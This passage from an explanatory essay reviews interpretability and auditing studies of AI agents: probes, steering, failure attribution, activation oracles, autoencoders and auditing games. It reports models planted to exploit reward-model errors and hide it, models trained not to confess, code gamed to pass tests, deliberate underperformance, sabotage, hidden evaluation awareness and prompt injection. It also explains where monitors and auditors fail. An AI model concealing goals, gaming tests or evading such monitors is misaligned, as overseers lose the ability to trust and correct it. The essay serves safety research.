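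When the probe flagged a step, the system changed 10 of the several thousand numbers in one layer's activations, the ones on which the probe's weights for harmful and harmless steps differed most. Another language model tried different strengths of this change and picked the action that it scored best for safety and usefulness. The share of harmful steps that went ahead fell from 74% to 17% for Llama, from 91% to 4% for Qwen and from 93% to 14% for Gemma. Part of this drop is due to the selection, since choosing the safest of several candidate actions would help under almost any method that varies them. On average, 18.5% of the steered outputs collapsed into repetition or broke off, compared with 2.2% without steering.

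Steering in the opposite direction made the agents less likely to refuse, which supports the claim that these dimensions influence the behaviour. Luo and colleagues also tested prompt injection in otherwise harmless tasks. The probe did not reliably flag the attack, but when they applied the steering anyway, the attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 6.7%. So a direction can remain useful for control in a setting where it no longer works for detection. Nobody knows which components write to these dimensions or read from them, and knowing this might explain why steering worked when the probe did not.

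In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026), of the bank Barclays, studied when agents call tools. They recorded activations from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B before each action, converted them into SAE features and trained linear probes on the features. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, with an accuracy of 75.3% for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Another rated the risk of the next tool call as low, medium or high, with accuracies of 90.3% and 88.5%. The GPT-OSS result was only 1.5 percentage points better than always answering "low", which would have scored 88.8% because 876 of the 987 calls in the test were low-risk.

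Ordinary probes on the raw activations did better on held-out data than the SAE probes, as in earlier comparisons on single prompts. Tatsat and Shater accept this but argue that SAE features are worth the drop in performance because an auditor can inspect them. Some features do look relevant, such as Gemma's strongest risk features, which concerned passwords and logins. But the strongest features for tool need had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", from which an auditor can learn more about the topic than about the decision.

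Tatsat and Shater also removed features to test their importance. Removing the top ten changed the probe's verdict in 4 of 10 GPT-OSS steps, while removing the top 200 changed it in 1 of 10 Gemma steps. The experiment therefore shows which features the probe depends on, and they say that testing the agent's own choice would require intervening while it writes.

Another of their results suggests that the probe detected whether a situation called for a tool, not whether the agent would use one. When GPT-OSS failed to make a necessary tool call, the probe indicated a need for one in about 75% of cases, compared with 74% across all test steps that required a tool. This makes the probe useful for catching omitted calls, but it doesn't explain why the agent omitted them.

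### Heads that locate a failure

The third study comes closer to tracing a mechanism, though the model it examines reads about an agent instead of acting as one. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave small language models the transcripts of failed episodes and asked which step caused the failure. The transcripts came from the Who&When benchmark and averaged 9 steps in one of its two sets and 29 in the other.

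Asking the models directly worked badly. On the shorter transcripts, no small model named the right step more than 24% of the time, whichever of three ways it was asked, while linear probes on the models' activations found it in 37% to 48% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information missing from the models' answers. Since the team trained the probes on labelled failures, part of the difference may come from what the probes learned from the labels.

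The researchers then looked for two kinds of attention head. "Locator" heads gave most of their attention to the step that had caused the failure, and "writer" heads contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. The researchers' procedure, called grafting, picks a step by a vote among up to five locator heads and adds the direction for that step's number to the writer heads' output. With grafting, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model improved from 14% with its best prompt to 30% on the shorter transcripts, and the smallest Qwen improved from 24% to 38%.

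This study identifies components and gives them a function, which neither of the other two studies does. But the researchers built the connection between the heads themselves, so the improvement shows that the locators' votes contain useful information, but not how the model normally arrives at its answer. It also does not explain why the original agent made its mistake, because the heads belong to the reader, not to the agent.

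Stronger models did better by reading the transcripts. On the shorter transcripts, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52% of the time, while the best probe on a small model reached 48%. On the longer ones, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39% and the best probe 29%, though that lead is uncertain because the longer set seems to have had only 28 test transcripts. Still, a team that wants to know where an episode went wrong, and can send its transcripts to a commercial model, has little reason to begin with probes or grafting. Transcript reading remains unreliable, since even the best result missed the right step in about half of the shorter transcripts.

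### Anthropic's lens on unspoken words

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a tool that could help with the question the web-agent study left open, namely when an agent commits to a plan. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it in detail, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces it to a wider audience. The tool, called the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, now or later. For each layer *l* it computes

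*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, word *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, word *t*)

The matrix *J*ₗ records how a small change to the activations at word *t* would change the last layer's activations at the same word or any later word *t*′. Its values are averaged over many positions in 1,000 prompts to remove effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying a new activation by *J*ₗ and passing the result through the model's normal output step gives a ranking of words.

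The logit lens that Aghzal and colleagues used assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer. The Jacobian lens corrects for the differences, so it can read earlier layers, although its readings remain noisy in roughly the first third of the model. Applied to the web agent, it might show "Search" becoming active well before layer 21, or already at the end of the prompt.

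One of Anthropic's examples resembles a step in an agent's episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read internet search results that contained a prompt injection, and the lens showed that the model had internally flagged the injection. This reading comes from a single prompt and doesn't show whether or how that recognition affected the model's actions in later steps.

In alignment tests, the lens surfaced words such as "leverage" and "panic" that the model's output did not make explicit, and sometimes "fake" or "fictional". Removing the representations behind "fake" and "fictional" could bring out misconduct that the model had not otherwise shown, much as in the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 described earlier. This is causal evidence about a readable intermediate result, which an ordinary probe does not provide. But a list of words is not a trace, because it does not show which components produced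 a concept in a particular episode. The basic lens also covers only single-token concepts such as "search", so it cannot show a longer thought such as "this test is probably outdated".

### What defenders say must be built

Supporters of mechanistic study can reply that these are weak tests of their programme. The agents in the first two studies of web and command-line tasks used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues found few natural examples of a harmful step developing over time, because such models are poor at long tasks. The autoencoder in the web study learned its features from ordinary text, where ideas such as keeping to a goal or choosing a tool may rarely appear in the form an agent uses. The probe it was compared with was trained on more than a thousand labelled actions from the same task used in the test.

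The last point is fair, so the SAE result is weak evidence about what a better autoencoder could do. The point about small models is less clear, because a stronger agent would provide more realistic failures but also have more components to search. The component changes in the web study failed on the same small model on which steering succeeded, so the model's size alone can't explain the difference.

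Aghzal and colleagues accept that current tools are inadequate and list what researchers would need to build:

- Benchmarks that specify an environment, a range of episodes, a failure and its true trigger, along with a way to judge whether an explanation is faithful, complete and useful.
- Attribution methods that can divide responsibility among many components, positions and steps, since the web study found no single component that reproduced the error.
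- Ways to construct comparable runs when each action changes what comes next. Existing methods assume that researchers know every state the environment can be in, which is untrue of the open web.
- Autoencoders trained on agents' episodes, methods that can find concepts with a more complicated structure than a single direction, and a shared vocabulary for the features.
- Methods that follow a model's beliefs from step to step and find the point at which it stops exploring and settles on a plan.
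- Evidence on whether a circuit found in one kind of agent, such as a web agent, also appears in others, such as coding agents.

The benchmark matters most, because without a known cause nobody can tell whether the other methods have found the right one. Luo and colleagues have built part of what it would need. Their tasks run in reproducible software containers and their agents always choose the most probable next word, which removes much of the variation that makes live websites hard to study. People have also checked a label for every step, but the labels record which steps were harmful without identifying their causes. For the deleted test, a benchmark would need a model organism with a known reason for deleting it.

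## Tests that set several methods the same hidden problem

For chat models, researchers have already built tests in which somebody knows the right answer. In an auditing game, one group trains a model organism and keeps its flaw secret, and human teams or AI agents then try to discover the flaw with a fixed set of tools. These games supply the comparison that system cards and incident reports lack, because different methods work on the same model. If the auditor is an AI agent, the organisers can also start it afresh many times, with and without a particular tool, and calculate

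effect of the tool = success rate with it − success rate without it

Human auditors get only one attempt each, since they know the answer afterwards.

### A hidden objective and where auditors found it

Several later studies use a game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Its target is a model that exploits errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers planted this objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first added invented documents to its pretraining text, the large body of text a model initially learns from. These documents were about a fictitious Oxford paper listing 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models, such as liking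 recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing this.

Someone who chats with the model might notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but to win, an auditor has to find the common cause, which is that the model knows about these supposed errors and exploits them. The game therefore tests whether auditors can explain the model's behaviour as well as detect it.

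*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played found the objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools make the difference. The paper also cites a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which access to the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replaced the human teams. A single agent won 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning.

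The SAE's contribution seems to have depended on the same data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that those agents could win with an SAE trained on the target's own training text but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. The SAE may have worked partly as an indirect way to search the documents.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with a newer auditor, agents given only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. The training data was therefore enough for an auditor who looked in the right part of it, though usually only a developer can make such a search.

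### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

A tool may do well in a single game because it happens to suit the flaw in question, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are easy to see in ordinary conversation. Others, such as giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but positive feedback, appear only under certain conditions. In one that resembles the misconduct of a coding agent, the model responds to an impossible programming problem by writing code that only produces the answers needed to pass the tests, then presents it as a complete solution.

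The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team trained them further not to. It trained some only to imitate answers with the confession removed. It also penalised the rest for confessing, which made them harder to question.

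The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it gave ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The team ran it 16 times for every model and set-up.

Seven of the additional tools were behavioural. Three of them let the auditor write the first words of the target's answer, have the target write the user's next message, or have it continue a text outside the chat format. These unusual formats can reveal what the model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. Another three were batch versions of these, which used a second model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. The seventh supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated tester. The other five tools used the target's internals: SAE features,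 the logit lens, an activation oracle (described below), steering towards honesty, and steering towards confession.

With chat alone, the auditor won 35.5% of the time. The batch tools raised this to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for prefilling. The same techniques without batches left the success rate at about 35%. The results for internal tools depended on how the team had trained the target:

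| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from the five internal tools | Batch text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Imitation | +6.7 points | 86.6% success |
| Invented documents | Imitation and penalties | −3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Example conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point | Modest gain |
| Example conversations | Imitation and penalties | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

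Each row is based on 14 models and 224 runs per tool, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance. The tools within each average also differ widely. In the first row, chat alone succeeded 40.2% of the time and steering towards honesty about 29%, so the other four internal tools averaged about 51%. Most of the gain over chat alone must have come from activation oracles and steering towards confession, because Sheshadri and colleagues report little benefit from SAEs or the logit lens on any type of model.

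Internal tools helped the auditor discover that some targets expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. Against the version in the first row, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with SAE features, which pointed it towards questions about AI policy, and in 14 with the activation oracle. But it also succeeded in 15 runs with batch prefilling and 15 with batch text completion. No internal tool helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. With batches of user messages, it found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the target kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

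The comparison slightly favoured the batch tools, because the auditor could give them a hint and call them again with a different one. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle returned readings from the same 50 general prompts every time, and the auditor could not put its own questions to the oracle. An internal tool that the auditor could apply to a suspicious answer might have done better.

### Why a useful tool may not help its user

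Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools did well when tested alone but gave the auditor little or no help, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. In one test of the tools alone, a model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who already knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output pointed towards it. The judge's task is much easier than the auditor's, because the auditor has to think of the behaviour first.

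Part of the gap arises because the auditor made poor use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the auditor never used it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening the target would probably have written anyway. The batch tools avoid both problems by generating varied prompts automatically.

Tools can also mislead auditors. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct that was not part of their behaviour, and the auditor followed these false leads. Auditors that read Petri's summaries asked the target roughly a third as many questions as auditors with chat alone. Half of the auditors with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from those summaries, such as self-preservation.

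Even relevant evidence did not always lead the auditor to the right idea. For the model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model was tailoring its answers to the tests. The auditor also misread behavioural evidence when Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, mistaking the enthusiasm for flattery.

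The gap therefore affects both kinds of tool. AuditBench is good evidence that access to internals is not enough to improve an automated auditor. It is weaker evidence that the internals lacked the information, since this auditor also made poor use of simple prompting techniques.

### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, trained further to take activations as input alongside a written question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents it as a general tool that researchers can ask any question. In training, it answers questions whose answers are known from the original text, and it predicts the words just before or after the point the activations came from. This training is meant to teach it to read activations in general, including those that contain something the text never states.

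*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it is hard to judge whether this works, because an oracle could use the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, as any reader would. Its answers might be correct but would add no information beyond the transcript. This may be one reason the oracles in CHIVE gave no advantage over careful reading.

The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in "evaluation" or in "deployment", with the two words in each order, because the oracle may favour the word it read last. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10%. One of these oracles invented a confident but irrelevant reason for an answer about electronic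 locks. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is hard to interpret too, since the concept can be present in the activations without the oracle being able to express it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in oracles after further training.

A natural-language autoencoder needs no question. One model turns an activation *h* into a short text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of

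‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation, which is a reason to expect it to describe what is there. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Claude models recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. They also made false statements about the input, for example naming a particular king when the text had mentioned only his dynasty. The general theme was usually right, and a claim that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

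The team then gave these autoencoders to auditors in the game with the fictitious Oxford paper. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the autoencoder to the answer and read that the chocolate was an instance of "known reward model biases". Auditors could find the cause this way without any training data, which Anthropic had not reliably seen with earlier tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any set-up.

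This result matters because knowledge of the model's internals helped an auditor explain behaviour it could already see. The advantage is small in absolute terms. A secondary account by Noqta (2026) puts the success rate at 12% to 15% with the autoencoders and under 3% for the baselines. The autoencoders did not help auditors who could search only the pretraining text, and they did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found.

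The results also depend on how success is defined. A report counts as a win if it establishes that the target knows of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, which is hard to establish by chatting with a model that conceals this knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The clause is reasonable, but it makes the comparison partly a test of whether an auditor can document what the model knows.

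Outside the game, the same tool helped to explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was probably Russian. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" in one of the prompts, a simple behavioural test, made no difference, though an investigator with only the transcripts might have blamed the mention of vodka.

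The autoencoders also indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. On ten of 16 standard evaluations, they flagged this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work. Nobody knows what the model believed, so the team checked only whether the readings changed as expected, for example by falling when prompts were rewritten to look more realistic. On a blackmail test, the autoencoders flagged fewer transcripts than a reader of the model's own text did, apparently because they sampled only 50 tokens of each long answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking the model a follow-up question might also work, as it did for the hidden-goal denials in FIBS, if the model answers honestly.

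Oracles and autoencoders describe what an activation seems to contain, not how the target model computed it. Their successes support using the model's internals, but provide little evidence about whether studying circuits is worth the effort.

### Wrong map or wrong goal

The games described so far involve chat models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) set an agent a much simpler problem that takes many steps. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The agent was given the whole grid as text, and the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

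The agent made more wrong moves in larger grids and in those with more walls. A wrong move has two possible explanations. The agent may be heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of where things are, or it may be heading for something else. In general,

move = best step towards *g* on map *b*

where *g* is what the agent is trying to reach and *b* is what it believes about the grid. If the agent goes up when it should go left, some wrong map with the right goal would produce that move, and so would the right map with some other goal. Watching more moves narrows the options but doesn't remove the ambiguity, because both map and goal are unknown.

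The second explanation was plausible. When the researchers put a useless key in the grid, the agent picked it up in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its wrong moves were steps towards the key. This behavioural experiment revealed the agent's attraction to the key, but could not explain the errors in grids without one.

To find out what the agent believed, the team trained a probe to predict whether a given square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The probe takes the square's coordinates and the activations at the end of the prompt, and applying it to every square gives a decoded map. A linear probe reached only about 39% accuracy, while a small neural network reached about 70%. The maps were blurred, but even in the largest grids the predicted positions of the agent and goal were less than two squares off on average.

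The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were correct on that map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal look like mistaken beliefs about the grid. Some wrong moves would be correct on the decoded map by chance. In a nearly open grid, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so about half of the wrong moves would be correct on a map with the goal in a random direction. In grids with few walls, 88.4% were correct on the decoded maps. In full mazes, only one direction is right, so about a quarter would be correct by chance, compared with 37.4% on the decoded maps. Both results are above chance, but the margin is much larger in the open grids.

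Over all moves, right and wrong, the true grid predicted about 87% of the agent's choices, and the decoded map predicted 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, though some increase was inevitable because more moves then count as correct.

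A probe was enough here, without a circuit, because the question was what the agent believed. Patching activations changed the agent's moves only when the researchers did it in all layers at once, so it is still unclear whether the agent uses the information where the probe reads it. A behavioural check would be to write the coordinates of the agent and the goal into the prompt and see whether the errors disappear.

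The probes were less useful for predicting the next move. A separate decoder identified it 66.5% of the time after the agent had finished reasoning and 41.5% before, compared with 25% for guessing. But by the end of its reasoning, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one move, so its output probabilities would predict that move better than the decoder.

A probe for whether the agent considers the deleted test valid could distinguish a mistaken belief from a knowing violation. Training it would be harder than training a probe in the grid world, where the correct label for every square is available without extra labelling work.

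### Planted flaws, short chats and the auditor's skill

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may develop gradually and spread through the model. But training a model not to confess may make a planted flaw harder to find. The average success rate in finding the same 14 behaviours was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which kind produces flaws that resemble natural ones.

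Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, so the results can't show how often the methods would wrongly flag a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of three saboteurs and two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly about once in 32 tries, so the evidence is encouraging but limited. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained in concealment.

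These games rarely resemble a long episode. AuditBench's example conversations last two turns. Its auditor looks for a standing habit of the model, whereas the coding agent's misconduct depends on a remark made 80 steps earlier. The newer tools are also hard to apply to long episodes. An autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long.

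Every ranking of tools depends on which auditor uses them. Anthropic's first auditing agents tended to fixate on early ideas, and the company developed and scored them on the same game. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use a tool well. A newer auditor raises a different problem, because its training data may describe the game. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper by Marks and colleagues.

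## What each kind of study costs, and how to weigh it

The success rates in auditing games don't account for the cost of building and running the tools. Cost matters because people who advise starting with simple methods assume these methods are cheap, which may not be true for long episodes.

| Method | Where most of the labour goes | What has to exist first | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns with changed text | Thinking of possible causes and reading transcripts | An environment that someone can restore to an earlier step | The model's ordinary interface, in most cases |
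| Probe | Labelling examples and looking for shortcuts | Labelled episodes, plus harmless ones for setting the threshold | Activations, from the agent or from a second model that rereads the transcript |
| Trace of a circuit | Interpreting the components and testing them | Usually a trained network that splits the model's computation into readable features | Weights and activations |

### Rerunning a long episode

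A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) uses this rule to estimate the total computation for its own experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, which combined probes with repeated attempts at maths problems. The repeated attempts, up to 256 per problem, used most of the computation, although each attempt involved only about 330 tokens.

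An agent's episode is much longer. Assume that each of the coding agent's 200 steps adds 2,000 tokens, so that the whole episode has 400,000. A researcher who restores it to step 139 and lets it finish pays for 61 steps, or 122,000 new tokens. But the agent also needs its history at every step, and a provider may charge for that text each time. Over the 61 steps, the history comes to

2,000 × (139 + 140 + … + 199) ≈ 20.6 million tokens

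Providers can store text they have already processed and charge less for reusing it. At assumed prices of $5 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million reused ones, one run costs about $11, of which new tokens account for 61 cents.

| Runs of each of two versions | Margin of error for rates near one half | Cost with stored history | Cost at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | $1,100 | $10,400 |
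| 1,000 | 4 points | $22,000 | $207,000 |

The prices are assumptions, but whatever they are, halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs, and the cost of rereading grows with roughly the square of the episode's length. Rare behaviour costs still more to study. An experiment with 10,000 runs, as many as Apollo's on falsified data, would cost about $110,000 at $11 a run. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can keep the processed history in memory and avoid most of the rereading.

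### Why probes are cheap, and when they are not

Once a probe exists, running it takes almost no additional computing. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes on Qwen2.5-32B with text monitors that judged the same model's answers. The best text monitor, a 4-billion-parameter model, needed about 760,000 times as much additional computing as one of the probes. Most of this difference follows from the rule that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token. The monitor performs about 8 billion operations per token, while a weighted sum of about 5,000 activations takes about 10,000.

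That ratio overstates how much compute a probe saves overall. The monitored model itself performs about 64 billion operations per token, so the text monitor adds about an eighth to the total. An operator might gladly accept that for better detection. The text monitor had an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.982 for the best probe. With thresholds intended to allow 5% false alarms, the text monitor flagged 5.6% of harmless answers and that probe flagged 19%. Another probe did better when the monitors scored answers as the model wrote them. It flagged 1.7% of safe answers, compared with 5.8% for the text monitor, but caught 91% of harmful ones, compared with 95%.

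The saving is larger for agents if the monitor is a big model that rereads the transcript at every step. In a 200-step episode like the one above, such a monitor would read about 40 million tokens, a hundred times the length of the episode, unless it could reuse stored text. To save money, Hollinsworth and colleagues had their outside monitors score only every fourth step of the BashArena episodes. In their other set of tasks, one agent could not monitor 228 of its own steps because the transcript no longer fitted in its context window. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the monitors as orders of magnitude more expensive than the probes, and suggest that cost is a likely reason developers had not monitored the agents involved in recent incidents.

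The probe's advantage depends on reusing activations that the agent computes anyway. If a second model has to reread the transcript to produce them, as with a closed agent, the operator pays to run that model, just as with a text monitor. Operators can also combine a probe with a text monitor. In Google's system for Gemini, the probe passed about 8% of cases to a language model, which cut the cost of running the language model to about a twelfth.

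Running many probes at once is feasible too. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) built readable probes that each apply a short logical rule to about four SAE features, such as "feature A or B is active, and C is not". With 1,000 of these running, a server kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. Computing only the features in the rules also avoids the memory needed for a full SAE. The probes averaged 80.5% accuracy on 24 tasks, compared with 81.7% for probes that could use all 16,000 features of an SAE. The best probes on raw activations were more accurate.

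Setting up a probe takes more resources than running it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that generating the text took the most computing and that fitting the probes took little. For the coding agent, a 1% false-alarm threshold needs 299 harmless episodes, or about 120 million tokens, which the operator would have to generate unless it could record them during ordinary work. At the width of Qwen3.5-397B, storing activations from six layers takes about 20 gigabytes per episode, or about 10 megabytes if the researcher keeps only those at the last token of each step.

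Labelling agents' steps takes little work only if the labeller does not have to read the whole episode. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a language model that was given one step at a time. When it relabelled a sample of steps with the full transcript and the agent's reasoning, 83% of its labels stayed the same. In a second sample, of steps chosen to be difficult, 52% did. Most of the changes were to steps it had first labelled undecidable, and both samples contained more doubtful steps than usual. Still, for questions about whole trajectories, labels based on single steps are sometimes wrong.

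### What a trace cost in 2025

The most detailed figures on the effort tracing takes come from Anthropic's work of March 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic wrote that understanding the circuits its method revealed took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Its researchers found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" means three, and failures take as long as successes, each satisfying trace of a short prompt took about 12 hours on average.

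That excludes building the tools. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which needs a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder is a network in which only a few features are active at once, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward networks. Researchers replace those networks with the transcoder and graph how strongly each active feature contributes to the others and to the next word. Ameisen and colleagues say training a transcoder can take significant cost and effort, which they spread over all its later uses. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

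About a hundred features are active at each token, so a 50-token prompt has about 5,000 active features and the coding agent's history would have about 40 million. Automatic pruning typically removes 90% of a graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. For the deleted test, the graph would not show why the agent looked back at its remark from step 60 instead of the instruction.

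Some of the initial work has since become easier. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing these graphs on popular open-weight models. *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter from the tool-hosting site Neuronpedia, lists ready-made transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, as well as software for training new ones on limited hardware. These models are far smaller than the agents whose long episodes raise the difficult safety questions.

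A finished graph may also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same output. The usual training penalty, which favors few active features, can encourage this. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but it suggests that researchers should set aside resources to check each trace by intervening in the original model.

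### When a trace is worth its cost

Let *q* be the chance that cheap methods answer a question, *g* the chance that a trace answers it when they have failed, *V* the value of an answer and *C* the cost of the trace. A plan to trace whatever the cheap methods leave unanswered pays if

(1 − *q*) × *g* × *V* > *C*

This test is slightly strict for someone who already knows that the cheap methods have failed, since they can drop the factor (1 − *q*). It is right for a laboratory deciding in advance whether to budget for a trace.

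For the coding agent, I assume an answer is worth $1 million because a company will use it to decide whether to give the agent access to its payroll system. I also assume a trace takes 120 hours at $100 an hour, or $12,000. That is the time it took to trace ten short prompts at the 2025 rate, and it is a low estimate given how long the agent's history is. The values of *q* and *g* below are also assumptions.

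| Question | *q* | *g* | Expected value of the trace | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: did the agent hide the deletion? | 95% | 10% | $5,000 | $12,000 | No |
| Transfer: would it switch off a payroll check? | 40% | 10% | $60,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| The same transfer question, with a sceptic's *g* | 40% | 1% | $6,000 | $12,000 | No |
| The same transfer question, with a $100,000 transcoder to train first | 40% | 10% | $60,000 | $112,000 | No |

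For detection, the cheap methods leave so little unanswered that a trace isn't worth its cost, even with a million dollars at stake. For transfer, *q* is lower, so whether a trace is worth its cost depends mainly on *g*. The break-even value of *g* is *C* / ((1 − *q*)*V*), or 2% here. It rises to about 19% if the full cost of the transcoder is assigned to one question, or to about 3% if that cost is split across 20 questions.

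The two sides disagree most about *g*. They would probably agree that *q* is high for detection, and a supporter of mechanistic study could accept every cost in the table. The 25% success rate from 2025 is a poor guide to *g*, because it applies to short prompts and counts a satisfying insight as a success, even though such an insight may not settle a safety question. Questions left after the cheap methods fail are also likely to be harder than average. The studies of agents so far give little reason to estimate a high *g*, since none traced a decision from start to finish and the best change to selected components fixed only 8.9% of errors. But they used small models and few tools, so they don't show that *g* is close to zero.

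Very high stakes make the calculation misleading. If *V* is a billion dollars, a trace pays at almost any *g*, but so does almost anything else that might produce an answer. The laboratory should then compare the trace with another use of the same money, such as more behavioural tests that would raise *q* by an amount Δ*q*. The trace is better only if

(1 − *q*) × *g* > Δ*q*

and *V* no longer matters. With *q* at 40% and *g* at 10%, the left side is 6 percentage points. If another $12,000 of tests would raise the chance of an answer from 40% to 47%, the company should buy the tests.

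The same reasoning shows when to try the simple method first. Let *c* be its cost, and assume that the trace's chance of success is *g* whether or not the simple method has failed. Starting with the simple method costs *c* + (1 − *q*)*C* on average, and starting with the trace costs *C* + (1 − *g*)*c*. The first is smaller when

*c* / *q* < *C* / *g*

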